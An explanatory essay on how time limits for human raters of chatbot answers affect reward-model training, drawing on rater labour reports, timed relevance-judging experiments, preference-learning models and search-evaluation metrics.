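# Whether rater time limits should mirror the attention of deployed users

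## How raters' time is limited and why it is disputed

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, and use the judgements to train and test later versions. Many raters have limited time for each judgement, whether the limit is set by a timer or by pay and productivity targets. Hurried raters tend to favour answers that are easy to skim and sound confident. Whether this is a defect in the training data is disputed, because many of the people who later use the chatbot will also be in a hurry.

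Suppose a chatbot has produced two answers to the question "Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back while I'm on blood pressure tablets?"

> **Answer A.** Yes, ibuprofen is fine for a sore back. You can take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day, but you should stop after a few days or if your stomach hurts.

> **Answer B.** Ibuprofen eases back pain by reducing inflammation, and many people take it for a few days without trouble. The usual dose is one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, with food. It helps to keep moving, since bed rest tends to slow recovery, and a heat pack in the evening may help too. Most sore backs improve within a few weeks. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure a little, so a short course is better than a long one. If your tablets are an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug (the name ends in -pril or -sartan), taking ibuprofen with them can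 damage your kidneys, especially if you also take a water tablet. It's then best to ask a pharmacist before taking any ibuprofen, and paracetamol is usually the safer choice.

Someone who reads four words a second can read 80 words in 20 seconds, which covers all of A and about a third of B, up to the advice on bed rest. Starting with B would not help, because the reader would run out of time just before the kidney warning. The 20-second reader picks A, which gives a plain yes and a dose. A reader with five minutes finishes both, has time to look up the interaction, and picks B, because A's yes makes no exception for the people it could hurt. B is still flawed, because it puts its most important sentence where a busy person is least likely to see it.

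### From a choice between answers to a trained model

A developer collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, whose job is to predict what raters will choose. It takes a question and an answer as input and gives a single number, r, as output. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model and familiar from chess ratings, is that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

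P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under its scores. If 80 of 100 raters choose response A over response B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, in A's favour. If 80 choose B, the gap is equally large in B's favour.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers to a large stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot's internal weights so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They build a reward model because it can score millions of answers that no rater will see, but it also carries the raters' habits into all those scores. The reward model normally learns from the question, the answers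 and the rater's pick, but not the reading time, so the data doesn't distinguish a considered preference for answer A from a failure to finish reading answer B.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

People still rate answers for the largest labs. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to describe how OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, so the scores also show which answers a contractor rated higher. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review too. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using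 AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

But ratings are no longer the only way to train chatbots. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by the American journalist Josh Dzieza, describes how this changed. Chatbots that learned from ratings became very good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough for much real work, and the industry began to worry about a plateau. Models could still improve at coding by trial and error, because a computer can check whether code runs. There is no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars having professionals write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer to a given question must contain. A language model can then mark any number of new answers against the rubric.

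The feature follows a writer, whom it calls Katya, who took such work through the data company Mercor. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then the criteria that made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. The second project was closer to the older kind of work. Raters judged real conversations on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. Many of these conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

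The labs do not publish how much of their training signal comes from each method. It seems that automatic checks dominate where an answer is plainly right or wrong, rubrics and AI graders have taken over much expert work, and human ratings matter most for everyday conversation, where quality depends partly on how an answer reads. The ibuprofen question belongs to that last group, though a rubric could cover its factual core.

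Some ratings are used to test a system rather than train it. Google told Engadget in December 2024 that its raters' scores did not directly affect its algorithms and were used, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems were working (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*). Hurried judgements influence a system less directly when used this way, but they still have an effect if the scores help a company decide which version to release.

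### Timers, targets and unpaid minutes

The fullest account of time limits is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published on 30 September 2025 (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because they lacked time, and 33% did so frequently every week.

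The union tested the survey on its own members and spread it through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The sample also includes content moderators and search raters, who do not compare chatbot answers. The interviews are better evidence than the percentages of how the limits work.

A worker at Telus, a vendor that supplies raters to Google, said that tasks are timed and that pay stops at the estimated time. In the worker's example, a rater has five minutes to check a video, which could be three hours long, for rule-breaking, and a rater who takes ten minutes is paid for five. Another Telus rater in the same report earned $14 an hour. At that wage, spending ten minutes on a five-minute task reduces pay to $7 an hour, so raters are allowed to read carefully but aren't paid for the extra time.

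A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, described harsher limits. On some projects, workers were expected to spend five minutes per task but had to read, grade and comment on an essay. Others had a maximum time, such as one hour, after which the task expired and the worker got nothing for it. A rater at a subcontractor called Digitive spent every day checking facts at five minutes a task, and the handling time was closely monitored.

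Reports from late 2026 describe the same practices. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026), a former public servant who reviewed AI output as gig work, recalls software that timed out and gave the task to someone else when a worker overran, and performance scores computed directly from task times. An October 2026 report by Bianet, a Turkish news site, follows a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. The project's workforce tripled in the same period, and the specialist's billed hours fell from twenty a week to three in total over the last two weeks. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Dzieza interviewed more than 30 such workers, and nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay.

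Raters worked under similar limits in 2023. Those rating Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two answers, and some admitted to guessing on technical subjects, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* put the shortest deadlines at three minutes. These figures come from different projects and do not establish a trend, but they suggest that a few minutes is a common allowance for a judgement and that the 20-second rater in the ibuprofen example is an extreme case. Even so, a rater with 60 seconds to compare two long technical answers is not much better off.

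Careless labels also have causes other than time limits. In the IBTimes Australia report on dismissals, one contractor who had worked for several firms admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose, which more time would not have prevented. The same report lists unusually fast work among the signs that make reviewers suspect a contractor of using AI, so some raters are under pressure to work quickly but risk suspicion if they do.

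### Why the limits are there

The reasons given in these accounts are money and output. A Digitive worker recalled that, before the contract was secure, a manager of Google's rating projects told staff, "You better get your times down or you won’t have a job". AWU-CWA and TechEquity link that pressure to vendors competing for the big technology companies' business. The specialist in the Bianet report thought the shorter limits and larger workforce were a way to improve performance metrics, since no task would sit idle.

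At $15 an hour, the median wage in the union survey, 20 seconds of a rater's time costs about 8 cents and five minutes costs $1.25. Before the vendor's margin, 100,000 comparisons would cost roughly $8,300 at 20 seconds each and $125,000 at five minutes each. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States. At that rate, the same comparisons would cost $100,000 and $1.5 million, respectively.

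No worker, manager or client in these accounts says that a time limit was meant to reproduce the attention of the chatbot's users. Some lab may still have considered the idea, since most of the testimony comes from workers, who may not hear everything the client's engineers have in mind. But the limits do not look designed for that purpose. A designer who wanted to imitate users would start by measuring how long they read, and would allow different times for a recipe and a drug interaction. The reported limits follow the vendor's estimate of how long a task takes, and sometimes the same five minutes covers a short item and an essay. Any resemblance between a rater's time and a user's is accidental, and a change of contract can end it.

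The limits exist to save money, but that does not show that they do harm. They could happen to be useful, and someone could defend them for reasons that the people who set them never considered.

### The two views

On the matching view, raters should judge answers with about as much time and attention as deployed users give them. Deployed users are people who use the finished system for their own purposes, like the person with the sore back. The strongest form of the argument is that an answer helps only through what the reader takes in. A warning at word 82 doesn't protect a user who stops at word 50, but a rater with five minutes will reward the chatbot for putting it there. Patient raters therefore train a chatbot for patient readers, who may be rare, and everyone else gets long answers with the useful part somewhere inside. A rater who reads as the user does will notice every wasted sentence,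 and the reward will be lower as a result.

On the careful-reader view, the reward should follow the judgement of someone who has read and checked the answer properly. How long a patient spends reading an answer about ibuprofen doesn't change the drug's effect on the kidneys. People ask a chatbot because they lack the time or knowledge to work the matter out, so they rely on someone else to have checked, and the rater is one of the few people placed to do so. A user's hurry is therefore a reason for the rater to take more care. If the rater only glances at answers, training will favour whatever pleases at a glance, and a false answer in a confident tone can do that as well as a true one.

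Both arguments have force, partly because they address slightly different questions. Asking whether raters should be rushed conflates how long they should read, what they should be asked, and whose verdict should count.

The timer controls reading time, but ratings also depend heavily on the instructions, which are a separate choice. The guide that Cox quotes calls for answers that show an understanding of the user's intent, help accurately and read naturally. Yet the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A rater under those instructions could have an hour for the ibuprofen pair and still choose A, because the trouble with A is not obvious from reading it. Google's contractors faced a similar restriction in December 2024, when, Engadget reported, new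 guidance told them not to skip specialised prompts and to rate the parts they understood, which for someone without medical training might be the layout and tone.

The question of authority is whose verdict should count: the rater's own preference, a pharmacist's assessment, or the choice that the person with the sore back would make after learning about the kidney risk. These can differ even when everyone reads at the same speed. Developers can also combine the settings freely. For example, a developer could give a rater five minutes to check both answers and then ask which would leave a person with 20 seconds better off. That rater might well reject A as unsafe and B as unreadable, and want a third answer with the warning in its first line.

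## What a time limit does to a judgement and to the reward learned from it

A time limit can affect the reward model only by changing the rater's choice, so its effect depends on what raters read before they choose. Raters skip much of the text even without a time limit.

### How raters read without a timer

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked raters' reading word by word. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, and the software recorded how long the pointer stayed on each word. Three hundred online participants each judged ten pairs of chatbot answers, which gave three judgements for each of 1,000 pairs. The dataset is called PreferRead.

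Participants had no time limit, and the instructions asked them to read both answers carefully. But they earned a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so quick readers made more per hour. On average the pointer rested on only about 55% of the words in the answers. Some of the gap is harmless, because readers pass over words like "a" and "the" too quickly to register. But participants rarely skipped words at the start of an answer and skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. It seems that many made up their minds partway through and saw no reason to finish the answer they rejected.

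Such a reader could miss the kidney warning in answer B of the ibuprofen example with no clock running at all.

De Langis and colleagues also compared raters who agreed with each other and raters who did not. Both groups had covered almost the same share of the words (58% and 57%), and the researchers concluded that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. This doesn't show that skimming is safe, because raters can agree on the wrong answer. If three raters all stop before the kidney warning, they will all choose answer A. Raters who disagreed had read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315, and had more often gone back and forth between the two answers. They were probably slower because their choices were harder, so the difference is not evidence that extra time makes raters worse.

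By the same figures, reading two answers of average length, about 136 words each, at roughly 325 milliseconds a word takes nearly a minute and a half, plus the time for the user's question. The mouse slowed people down, but even at four words a second the two answers would take 68 seconds. The Bard raters who had 60 seconds for a choice could not have finished reading a pair this long.

Reading to the end may not be enough either. In a 2023 experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, people noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. The answers came from chatbots of that time, but the finding is about readers, who have changed less. Participants got £0.30 for giving a pair of answers overall scores and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and the median pay came to just over £13 an hour. At that rate, the overall scores took less than 83 seconds and the error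 check less than 166. Checking for errors is a separate task from forming a preference and takes longer, so a time limit that is long enough for the preference may be too short for the check.

### Experiments that varied the time

The most direct experiments on time limits come from research on search engines, where assessors decide whether a document is relevant to a query. The assessors read under a time limit, and researchers can check their judgements against labels from earlier assessors, though judging one news article differs from comparing two chatbot answers.

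Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) found in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* that judgements were best when workers had 25 to 30 seconds per document, and that time limits improved quality compared with no limit. The details, which Maddalena sets out in *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, make this weaker support for hurrying raters than it appears on its own.

The study measured quality with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. In the first of four experiments, workers had no time limit. Their median time was 13 seconds, and the majority verdicts of five American workers reached a kappa of 0.50. In the fourth experiment, each document stayed on the screen for a fixed time, and workers could not move on early. The total time per document was always 150 seconds, split, for example, among 25 workers at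 6 seconds each, five at 30 or three at 50. American workers did best at 30 seconds, with a kappa of 0.61, and Indian workers at 25 seconds, with 0.53.

In the fourth experiment nobody could leave early, so the timer set a minimum as well as a maximum. The best setting kept people looking for about twice as long as the typical worker chose to without a limit. In the third experiment, where workers could leave early, a 15-second limit gave a kappa of 0.50 and a 30-second limit gave 0.48, about the same as with no limit. Against a second set of reference labels, 15 seconds was clearly better than 30. The gain in the fourth experiment therefore seems to come at least as much from preventing rushing as from preventing dawdling. A pay target that rewards finishing early encourages rushing in people who are already inclined to it.

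Very short limits lowered agreement only moderately. American workers who saw a document for three seconds reached a kappa of 0.39, against 0.52 at 15 seconds. A person can read about a dozen words in three seconds, enough to tell what an article is about. In the fourth experiment, judgements were worst on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Maddalena suggests that timed judging may suit general topics better.

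Rahbariasl (2018), in *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, tested time limits on 48 participants in a university laboratory. Each judged 120 documents, half of them relevant. Accuracy was 70% with a 15-second limit, 70% with 30 seconds and 72% with 60 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), the published version of the study with 60 participants, also reports that a 15-second limit sped up judging without significantly affecting quality.

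But participants took only 17 seconds on average when they had 60, and 9 when they had 15. The experiment therefore compared quick judgements with slightly slower ones, and it provides little evidence about what a rater could do by reading for a full minute.

The kind of mistake also changed, which the accuracy figures don't show. A judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts as right, which here means irrelevant documents accepted as relevant. This rate rose from 23% with a 60-second limit to 26% with 30 seconds and 30% with 15, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 experiments. Hurried participants also accepted more of the relevant documents, 68% against 64%. They were more willing to accept any document, and because half the documents were relevant, the extra correct acceptances nearly made up for the extra errors.

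With a different mix of right and wrong answers, overall accuracy would be misleading. If 90 of every 100 answers were right and judges kept the same rates, the 15-second judge would be correct 68% of the time and the 60-second judge 65%, even though the 15-second judge lets through more of the bad answers. Someone choosing a time limit by overall accuracy would pick the 15-second one. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a bad answer does, and for a drug interaction, accepting a bad answer can do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

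Some questions are too hard to answer in a hurry. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tried to collect such questions for *QuALITY*, a reading test for AI systems. Writers read stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words and wrote questions with four possible answers. Timed participants read a question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to answer. Other participants read the whole text without a time limit.

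For 49.9% of the questions in the final set, most of the timed readers chose the wrong answer. When a fresh group of untimed readers tried a sample of these questions, their majority answer was right 89.1% of the time. The timed readers were making an effort. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer and averaged $1.03 for ten questions, so they got about five right, twice as many as they would have by guessing.

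We can't tell from the 49.9% figure how often hurried readers go wrong in ordinary reading, because the question writers earned bonuses for questions that timed readers missed and untimed readers got right. The texts were also much longer than most chatbot answers. At four words a second, a reader covers only 160 words in 40 seconds. Pang and colleagues showed that a question can have a clear answer that nearly every patient reader finds and most hurried readers miss. Such questions were most common for fiction, at 55%, compared with 40% for magazine articles. Perhaps this is because readers of a story have to work out a motive from several scenes, while an article usually states its point. The stories may also have been longer.

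### Which qualities survive haste

None of these experiments had people compare chatbot answers under different time limits, so what a hurried rater can still judge has to be inferred from similar tasks. It seems fairly safe to say that they can tell whether an answer is on the right subject, whether it opens with a direct reply, how it is laid out and how confident it sounds. They will probably also notice an obvious mistake in the first few lines.

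It is easier to miss a point near the end of a long answer, a contradiction between two distant sentences, or a false statement that resembles the true ones around it. Omissions may be the easiest to miss. A rater can discover the exception missing from answer A on ibuprofen by knowing about ACE inhibitors, looking the matter up, or reading to the end of answer B, each of which takes time or training.

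Haste weakens the effect of some differences between answers on raters' judgements much more than others. A developer could average away random errors by collecting more labels, but that would not correct this uneven effect.

### Close differences and hidden ones

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models what this does to the reward. The model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the votes for an answer divided by the votes against it, so an even split has log-odds of zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the gap between the two answers' scores. Xing assumes instead that

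log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would find after full deliberation. The attention multiplier, β, determines how strongly this difference affects the choice, and is zero when the rater notices nothing relevant. The default pull, η, covers whatever sways the choice regardless of quality, such as format, order or tone.

Suppose first that there is no default pull and that 55% of raters prefer one answer, which means log-odds of about 0.2. The answers may be nearly equal (Δ = 0.2) and the raters fully attentive (β = 1), a comparison Xing calls hard because close. Or one answer may be much better (Δ = 2) but the raters could hardly see why (β = 0.1), which makes the comparison hard because hidden. The votes are identical, so a standard reward model assigns a gap of 0.2 in both cases, which is correct for the close comparison but only a tenth of the true difference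 for the hidden one.

Xing takes the equation's form from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of information. β is one divided by that cost. The Telus raters whose pay stopped at the estimated time had to do any further checking unpaid, which in these terms raises the cost of information and so lowers β.

Psychologists' models of timed choice lead to a similar equation. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses one in which noisy evidence for one option or the other accumulates until it reaches a threshold, a. The log-odds of the choice are then 2a times the true difference, so a has the same role as β. With a true difference of 1 and a threshold of 1, people choose the better option 88% of the time. Halving the threshold cuts the average decision time by about 70%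 and lowers that rate to 73%. Sawarni and colleagues treat the threshold as a feature of the person and the task, but a deadline would presumably force people to use a lower one.

This suggests that accuracy rises smoothly with reading time, which probably overstates how accurate hurried readers are. In the threshold model, evidence about the true difference starts arriving at once, but a reader of answer B gets no evidence about kidneys until the sentence that mentions them. Someone who stops one sentence earlier has learned nothing about the main difference between the answers.

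### When the majority changes sides

The default pull makes matters worse. Suppose that the careful answer is better by Δ = 2, but that its length and hedged tone put raters off a little, so that η = −0.5. These values are invented, but they show how the vote depends on attention:

| Attention multiplier β | Log-odds for the careful answer | Votes for the careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
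| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 43% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 38% |

The default pull is the same in every row, and an attentive rater easily overrides it. As β falls, the real difference between the answers counts for less, and the majority preference reverses at β = 0.25. Below that point, the reward model scores the careless answer higher, and reinforcement learning will produce more answers like it.

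Collecting more votes would not correct the ranking. With 10,000 raters at β = 0.1, the developer would know to within about one percentage point that 43% prefer the careful answer, and would be more confident in the wrong ranking. The developer could not discover the mistake by studying the votes either, because the same 43% would result if the careful answer were slightly worse, with Δ = −0.3, and raters had judged it with full attention and no default pull. Xing proves that, in general, choices alone cannot separate quality from attention and default pull, whatever method the developer uses to analyse them.

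A minority of attentive raters can be enough to preserve the careful answer's majority. If they have β = 1 and the rest have β = 0.1, they need to make up at least 19% of the total. The careful answer's lead in the reward would still be far smaller than its lead in quality.

Without a default pull, collecting more votes can make up for inattention. When the difference between two answers is small, the number of votes needed to tell which is better grows roughly as 1/β², so raters at β = 0.1 must supply about 100 times as many as raters at β = 1. Five minutes of a rater's time costs 15 times as much as 20 seconds, so 20-second votes are better value only if raters' attention, as measured by β, is more than about a quarter (1/√15 ≈ 0.26) of what it would be with five minutes. That is probably the case for spotting an answer on the wrong subject, but almost certainly not for the ibuprofen pair.

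### Why equal time does not mean equal attention

Low attention doesn't change the ranking of answers if it is equally low everywhere and there is no default pull. Each answer's score is then β times its true quality. At β = 0.1, the gaps between scores are a tenth of their true size, but the order is correct and a developer can scale the scores back up. If raters also have a consistent taste for, say, short answers, the fitted score becomes β times quality plus a bonus for being short. The reward model can represent this bonus, so nothing in the fit will look wrong. The lower β is, the more the bonus matters relative to quality.

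When attention differs between pairs, the ranking can be wrong even without a default pull. Xing gives an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of attention multipliers, the votes are as follows:

| Pair | True difference | β | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X against Z | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
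| Y against Z | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% |

β has no upper limit in the model, and only its relative size matters here. The better answer wins every vote. But if each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z, so the reward model ranks Y above X.

This could happen if Z contains a false claim that Y contradicts in its first line, so anyone who compares the two notices the problem. X is the best answer but deals with the claim in its last paragraph, which few raters reach. Raters therefore strongly prefer Y to Z but only slightly prefer X to Z. A reward model gives each answer one score, so the gap between X and Z has to equal the gap between X and Y plus the gap between Y and Z. The votes imply a gap of 0.4 between X and Z, but the other two gaps add up to 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4. No set of scores can match all three, so the fitted scores are a compromise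 in which Y's large win over Z counts for more than its narrow loss to X.

A uniform timer guarantees that attention will differ between pairs, because twenty seconds is ample for two one-line answers but far too short for two long ones about drug interactions. The five-minute allowances that covered both a short item and an essay would have had the same effect. A developer who wanted equal attention would have to vary the time with the length and difficulty of the pair.

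Real votes show some sign of such inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model could explain the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. The misfit accounted for 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from noise. Noise alone would produce a misfit that large less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could the mix of different questions and voters.

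### What the rater's speed can add

Raters' votes don't show whether a difference is small or hidden, so an obvious step is to record how long each rater took. Xing tested this idea on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was nearer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken gave a little information about the size of the difference, compared with almost none from a single choice.

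In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) built a training method on the same principle, treating quicker choices as stronger preferences. In tests with simulated response times, it matched the standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. They warn that speed reliably indicates preference strength only among choices made by one rater or on similar tasks, because some people are faster and some texts take longer to read.

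A quick choice could mislead when the difference between two answers is hidden. A rater who sees answer A's plain "yes" and picks it after ten seconds appears to have a strong preference, even though they have had no chance to see the reason against it. The time reflects only how clearly the evidence they noticed pointed one way. A strict limit also cuts off the long deliberations that would have marked a pair as difficult.

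All of this counts as distortion only if Δ is the right target. Xing defines Δ as the judgement that the developer wants raters to make after taking in everything relevant, so the model assumes the careful-reader view. A defender of the matching view could accept every equation but reject that definition, because users often miss the same things that raters miss. This is a good reason to give B little credit for a warning that nobody reads, but a much weaker reason to reward A, whose "yes" the hurried user will read and may act on.

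## What a busy reader gains from short and confident answers

Someone who defends the matching view but rejects Xing's definition of quality needs another one. The natural choice is to define quality as what readers get from an answer in the time they will actually spend on it. Search-engine researchers came to a similar definition several years before ChatGPT, because their careful judges valued documents that real searchers abandoned.

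### Documents that careful judges overrated

Researchers use relevance judgements, like those in the timed experiments, to test search engines. An engine scores well if it ranks documents judged relevant near the top. Researchers want these judgements to reflect how useful a document would be to real searchers, but they differ systematically from searchers' clicks and the time they spend on each document.

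In *Relevance and Effort* (2014), Yilmaz, Verma and colleagues traced part of this mismatch to effort. Judges learn to look for evidence that a document is relevant, so they may spend a long time searching a complex one for the useful passage. Searchers are less patient and tend to give up if they don't soon see anything relevant, so the document is of little use to those who leave before reaching that passage. The researchers found that the effort of finding information plays an important part in a document's usefulness, and that the usual judgements ignore it.

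Answer B in the ibuprofen example has the same problem. Its kidney warning ends at word 109, so someone reading four words a second needs about 27 seconds to reach that point.

The experiments on timed relevance judging counted hurried judges as wrong when they rejected a hard-to-read document that earlier assessors had accepted, even if most searchers would have given up on it too. Some of the judgments marked as errors may have been reasonable predictions of what a searcher would do.

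Yilmaz and colleagues proposed that judges assess effort as well as relevance, possibly as two separate judgements. They did not propose giving judges less time, so their work supports the matching view's criticism of careful judges but not its remedy.

Jiang, He and Allan (2017), in *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, tested both ideas by giving 28 students four search tasks each, with ten minutes per task. Students were asked to read as they normally would and could abandon a page at any point. They rated each page as they left it, including how useful it was and how much effort it took. After each search, they went back to every page they had visited, spent at least 30 seconds on it and rated it again. They also rated the search as a whole.

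The researchers then measured how well the page ratings predicted the ratings of the whole search. The table shows the share of variation that each set of page ratings explained, adjusted for the number of ratings used. The predictions in every row also use facts about the student, such as age and experience with search engines.

| Page ratings used | Satisfaction | Frustration | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
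| None | 12% | 6% | 11% |
| Relevance | 23% | 9% | 18% |
| Usefulness, rated on the spot | 29% | 14% | 35% |
| Usefulness, rated after a second look | 25% | 15% | 36% |
| Relevance, effort, novelty, clarity and reliability | 31% | 25% | 33% |

Ratings from a normal reading predicted the students' experience about as well as ratings from a second, closer look. The choice of questions mattered more. Adding four questions to the one about relevance raised the share of frustration that the ratings explained from 9% to 25%. Effort was only one of the four, so its own contribution is unclear, and a student annoyed by a search may have marked everything down. Still, the study gives a developer more reason to ask raters about effort than to shorten their reading time.

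The students were judging their own searches, which is easier than judging for someone else. When the same student rated a page's relevance and its usefulness, the two ratings correlated at 0.83. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which outside assessors rated relevance, searchers rated usefulness, and the correlation was only 0.33.

### Counting only what the reader reaches

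Mark Smucker and Charles Clarke turned the same concern into a formula in 2012. Their measure, time-biased gain, estimates how much a user gets from a list of search results before leaving. Dean-Hall, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating Contextual Suggestion*, give it as a sum over the items in the list:

total gain = g₁D(T(1)) + g₂D(T(2)) + g₃D(T(3)) + …

Here g₁ is the user's gain from the first item, g₂ the gain from the second, and so on. T(k) is the number of seconds it takes to reach item k, and D(t) is the share of users still there after t seconds. Smucker and Clarke estimated from the logs of a commercial search engine that half the remaining users leave every 224 seconds, so D(t) = 2^(−t/224).

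Suppose the first result in a list is useless and the second is the one a searcher needs, with a gain of 1. If the first is a long article that takes two minutes to rule out, only 69% of users reach the second, and the list scores 0.69. If a short summary lets users dismiss the first in eight seconds, 98% reach the second and the score rises to 0.98. *Time-Biased Gain* (Clarke, 2013) lists document length, near-duplicates and summaries among the factors the measure can reflect. The score is also easy to interpret, since it can be the number of relevant documents a user sees.

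Dean-Hall and colleagues used two measures to rank 27 systems that suggested places to visit in an unfamiliar city. The usual measure counted the good suggestions among the first five, regardless of how long a traveller took to read them. Time-biased gain accounted for that time and for suggestions that put people off. With this measure, 63% of the systems kept their rank or moved by one place, but a few moved considerably, including one that fell by six.

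The formula is useful for the dispute about raters because it separates how long users stay (D) from what an item is worth to someone who reads it (g), which a rushed rating mixes together. Logs can be used to estimate D but not g. In the travel study, travellers judged only whether they liked the web page for a suggestion, while trained assessors judged whether the place suited the city, season and time of day. A suggestion had to pass both tests to count as a gain.

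Gains in the travel study were never negative, but a false statement can leave a reader worse off. If an item's gain g is negative, putting it early increases the harm because more people reach it. For users on ACE inhibitors, answer A should therefore lose credit for its early reassurance, just as answer B does for its late warning. Only someone who knows about the drug interaction would give A's first sentence a negative value.

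### A short answer, a long one and a reordered one

The same calculation applies within a single answer, with facts in place of documents. At four words a second, readers see a fact at word 200 only if they stay for 50 seconds, but nearly all of them see a fact at word 20. Suppose 60% of readers stay for 20 seconds, long enough to read 80 words, and 40% stay for 60 seconds, long enough to read 240.

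Suppose a question calls for one key fact, worth 1 point to anyone who reads it, and some background, worth half a point to anyone who reads all of it. A long answer gives the background first and reaches the key fact at word 200. A short answer gives the key fact at word 20 and leaves out the background. A reordered answer is as long as the long one but gives the key fact at word 20, followed by the background.

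| Answer | Gain for a 20-second reader | Gain for a 60-second reader | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Short | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Reordered | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The long answer helps the patient 40% of readers a great deal and the other 60% not at all. It would match the short answer's average benefit only if the background were worth one and a half times as much as the key fact. A rater who read everything and judged only the content would prefer the long answer, and so would train the chatbot to give readers less benefit on average. This is the most persuasive case for the matching view, because the careful rater has made no mistake about the facts.

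The reordered answer is best for both groups, but neither kind of rater will reliably pick it. The patient rater finds the same content in the long and reordered answers, so their only reason to prefer one is a feeling that it was easier to read. The 20-second rater finds the key fact in both the short and reordered answers but never reaches the background that would benefit 40% of users. Raters whose reading times varied as much as the users' would favour the reordered answer in aggregate, but raters who were all given the typical user's reading time would not.

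The comparison between short and long answers also depends heavily on how quickly people leave. If users left at the rate in the search logs, 86% would still be reading after 50 seconds. The long answer would then average about 1.3 points, ahead of the short one at 1.0 and just behind the reordered one at 1.4. The search figure describes whole sessions with a list of results, and people probably abandon a single block of text sooner. But anyone trading completeness for brevity needs to know how long that product's users stay. Putting the key fact first is a good choice under either assumption about how quickly users leave.

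### Experiments with hurried readers

Studies of web reading suggest that people skip most of the text on a page. *How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) reports a test in which 79% of participants always scanned a new page and only 16% read word by word. *Follow web standards*, a US government guide to writing for websites, cites a 2008 analysis of 45,237 page views in which users read about 18% of the words on a page, and a smaller share on longer pages. The guide advises writers who want people to read half of a page to limit it to 110 words, so that readers take in about 55 words, or 14 seconds of reading. The exact percentages may not carry over to chatbot answers, which lack the menus and advertisements of a web page and which people may read more closely because they asked a question.

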